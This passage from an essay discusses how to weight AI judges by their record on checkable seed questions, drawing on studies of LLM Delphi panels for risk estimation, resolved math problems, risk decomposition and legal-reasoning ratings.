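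A second option is to use questions that specialists can answer and the judges can't, as in the debate experiments where only the debaters could read the story. This is closer to the real situation because the judge has to assess an argument without already knowing the conclusion. It's hard to arrange with AI judges, which may have read the specialists' publications during training. The specialists may also be wrong. If they are wrong about 5% of the questions, a judge that makes all the same mistakes scores 100%, while a judge that makes no mistakes scores 95%. The better judge would get less weight, and this matters most on questions where the specialists are unreliable.

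The third option is to ask the judges now and wait for the answers. Mathematics has recently become a good source of such questions. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI used a computer-checked proof to refute a hypothesis that many results in computer science had relied on. A judge that had given the hypothesis a 95% chance of being true would have received a Brier score of 0.90. Neither the judge nor the analyst could have known the answer beforehand, because the question was still open when the judge answered.

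The questions that get answered first are not a random sample. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published solutions or progress on 372. A judge's record on those 372 might not apply to the rest, which were presumably harder for AI. A proof also settles a question, which evidence rarely does in medicine or politics.

For rare disasters, an analyst learns very little by waiting, even when the question resolves. If one judge gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen, the outcome favours the second judge by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Telling the two judges apart would take dozens of independent risks of the same kind.

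### Estimating risks that nobody can observe

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz combined several of these substitutes. They had language models estimate risks using the Delphi procedure, in which panellists give estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Each panel consisted of five copies of one model playing different specialists.

For the checkable part, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. The estimates of the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for averaging the other agents' results. The panellists' stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true rate 39% to 80% of the time,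 depending on the benchmark.

This is good evidence that the models can estimate success rates on benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz want to estimate quantities further removed from benchmarks, such as the chance that criminals with an AI assistant will succeed in developing malware. They had no true answers for these, so they compared the panels with human experts. On the malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from one group of experts by an average of 5.0 points, and that group differed from a second group by 16.6 points. Agreement with experts is reassuring only to the extent that the experts are right, and here at least one of the two groups must have been substantially wrong.

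The models and the experts agreed most closely on questions close to what was already known, and less on distant projections. Both models estimated that the ice sheets would add about 65 mm to sea level by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Their benchmark records would not help an analyst choose between them, because their average errors were almost the same (5.7, 4.5 and 5.6 points for GPT-5.1, and 6.1, 4.9 and 4.9 for Claude).

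On one benchmark of checkable questions, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate. An analyst who expects the target questions to require extrapolation should choose more seed questions that also require it, even though they will make every judge look worse.

Some errors are specific to one target question, and no record on seed questions could predict them. When Lorenz and Fritz asked how much money a ransomware victim would pay, four of the five panellists on each panel started from the average over all victims instead of the average among those who paid. The researchers noticed this by reading the panellists' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the experts'.

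Lorenz and Fritz treat the checkable questions as a test that any reliable estimator must pass, but not as proof of reliability. This also seems right for weighting judges. An analyst has good reason to drop a judge that does badly on easier questions of a similar kind. But when two judges both do well, a small difference between their scores is a poor reason to let one overrule the other on a much more distant question.

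Risk analysts can also use checkable questions by breaking a risk into parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop with 22 experts, traces this method to the American reactor safety study of 1975. That study divided a possible accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. An analyst could do the same with a cyberattack and use seed questions for the steps that have been observed.

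A judge with a good record on the separate steps of an attack can still be far off about the whole attack. If an attack has four steps and the judge gives each an 80% chance of success, those estimates imply a 41% chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the true figure is 70% for each step, the chance is 24%. The list of steps may also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems that people use for almost anything. A judge could be perfectly calibrated about every step on the list without having considered an attack that isn't on it.

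### Questions with no agreed answer

Some questions can never be checked, because informed people disagree about what a good answer would be. Legal reasoning is one example. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* had three people and three AI judges rate how models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The people barely agreed about how comprehensive the reasoning was, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judges agreed with each other more, scoring 0.41, but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (between 0.16 and 0.33).

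Those correlations are stronger than they look, because the people agreed so little that an average of three ratings is mostly noise. Even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with that average.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found almost no connection between the quality of a model's reasoning and whether it predicted the court's ruling correctly. If an analyst used those rulings as seeds, the AI judges that predicted them best might therefore be no better than the others at recognising a good legal argument.

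An analyst can sometimes replace a question of value with a factual one. "Is this decision fair?" has no answer key, but a survey can find what share of patients would call the decision fair. A judge's record on such factual questions shows how well it predicts what patients think. Somebody still has to decide whether to ask patients, doctors or taxpayers, and whether the majority's opinion should settle the matter.

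Many practical questions combine factual questions with value judgments. Before a hospital changes the order in which it treats patients, it needs to know how many lives the change would save and how much longer other patients would wait. Seed questions about other hospitals, where the answers are known, could show which judges estimate such numbers well, and it makes sense to give those judges' estimates more weight. But their record doesn't justify giving them more say in how many extra weeks of waiting are worth one life saved.
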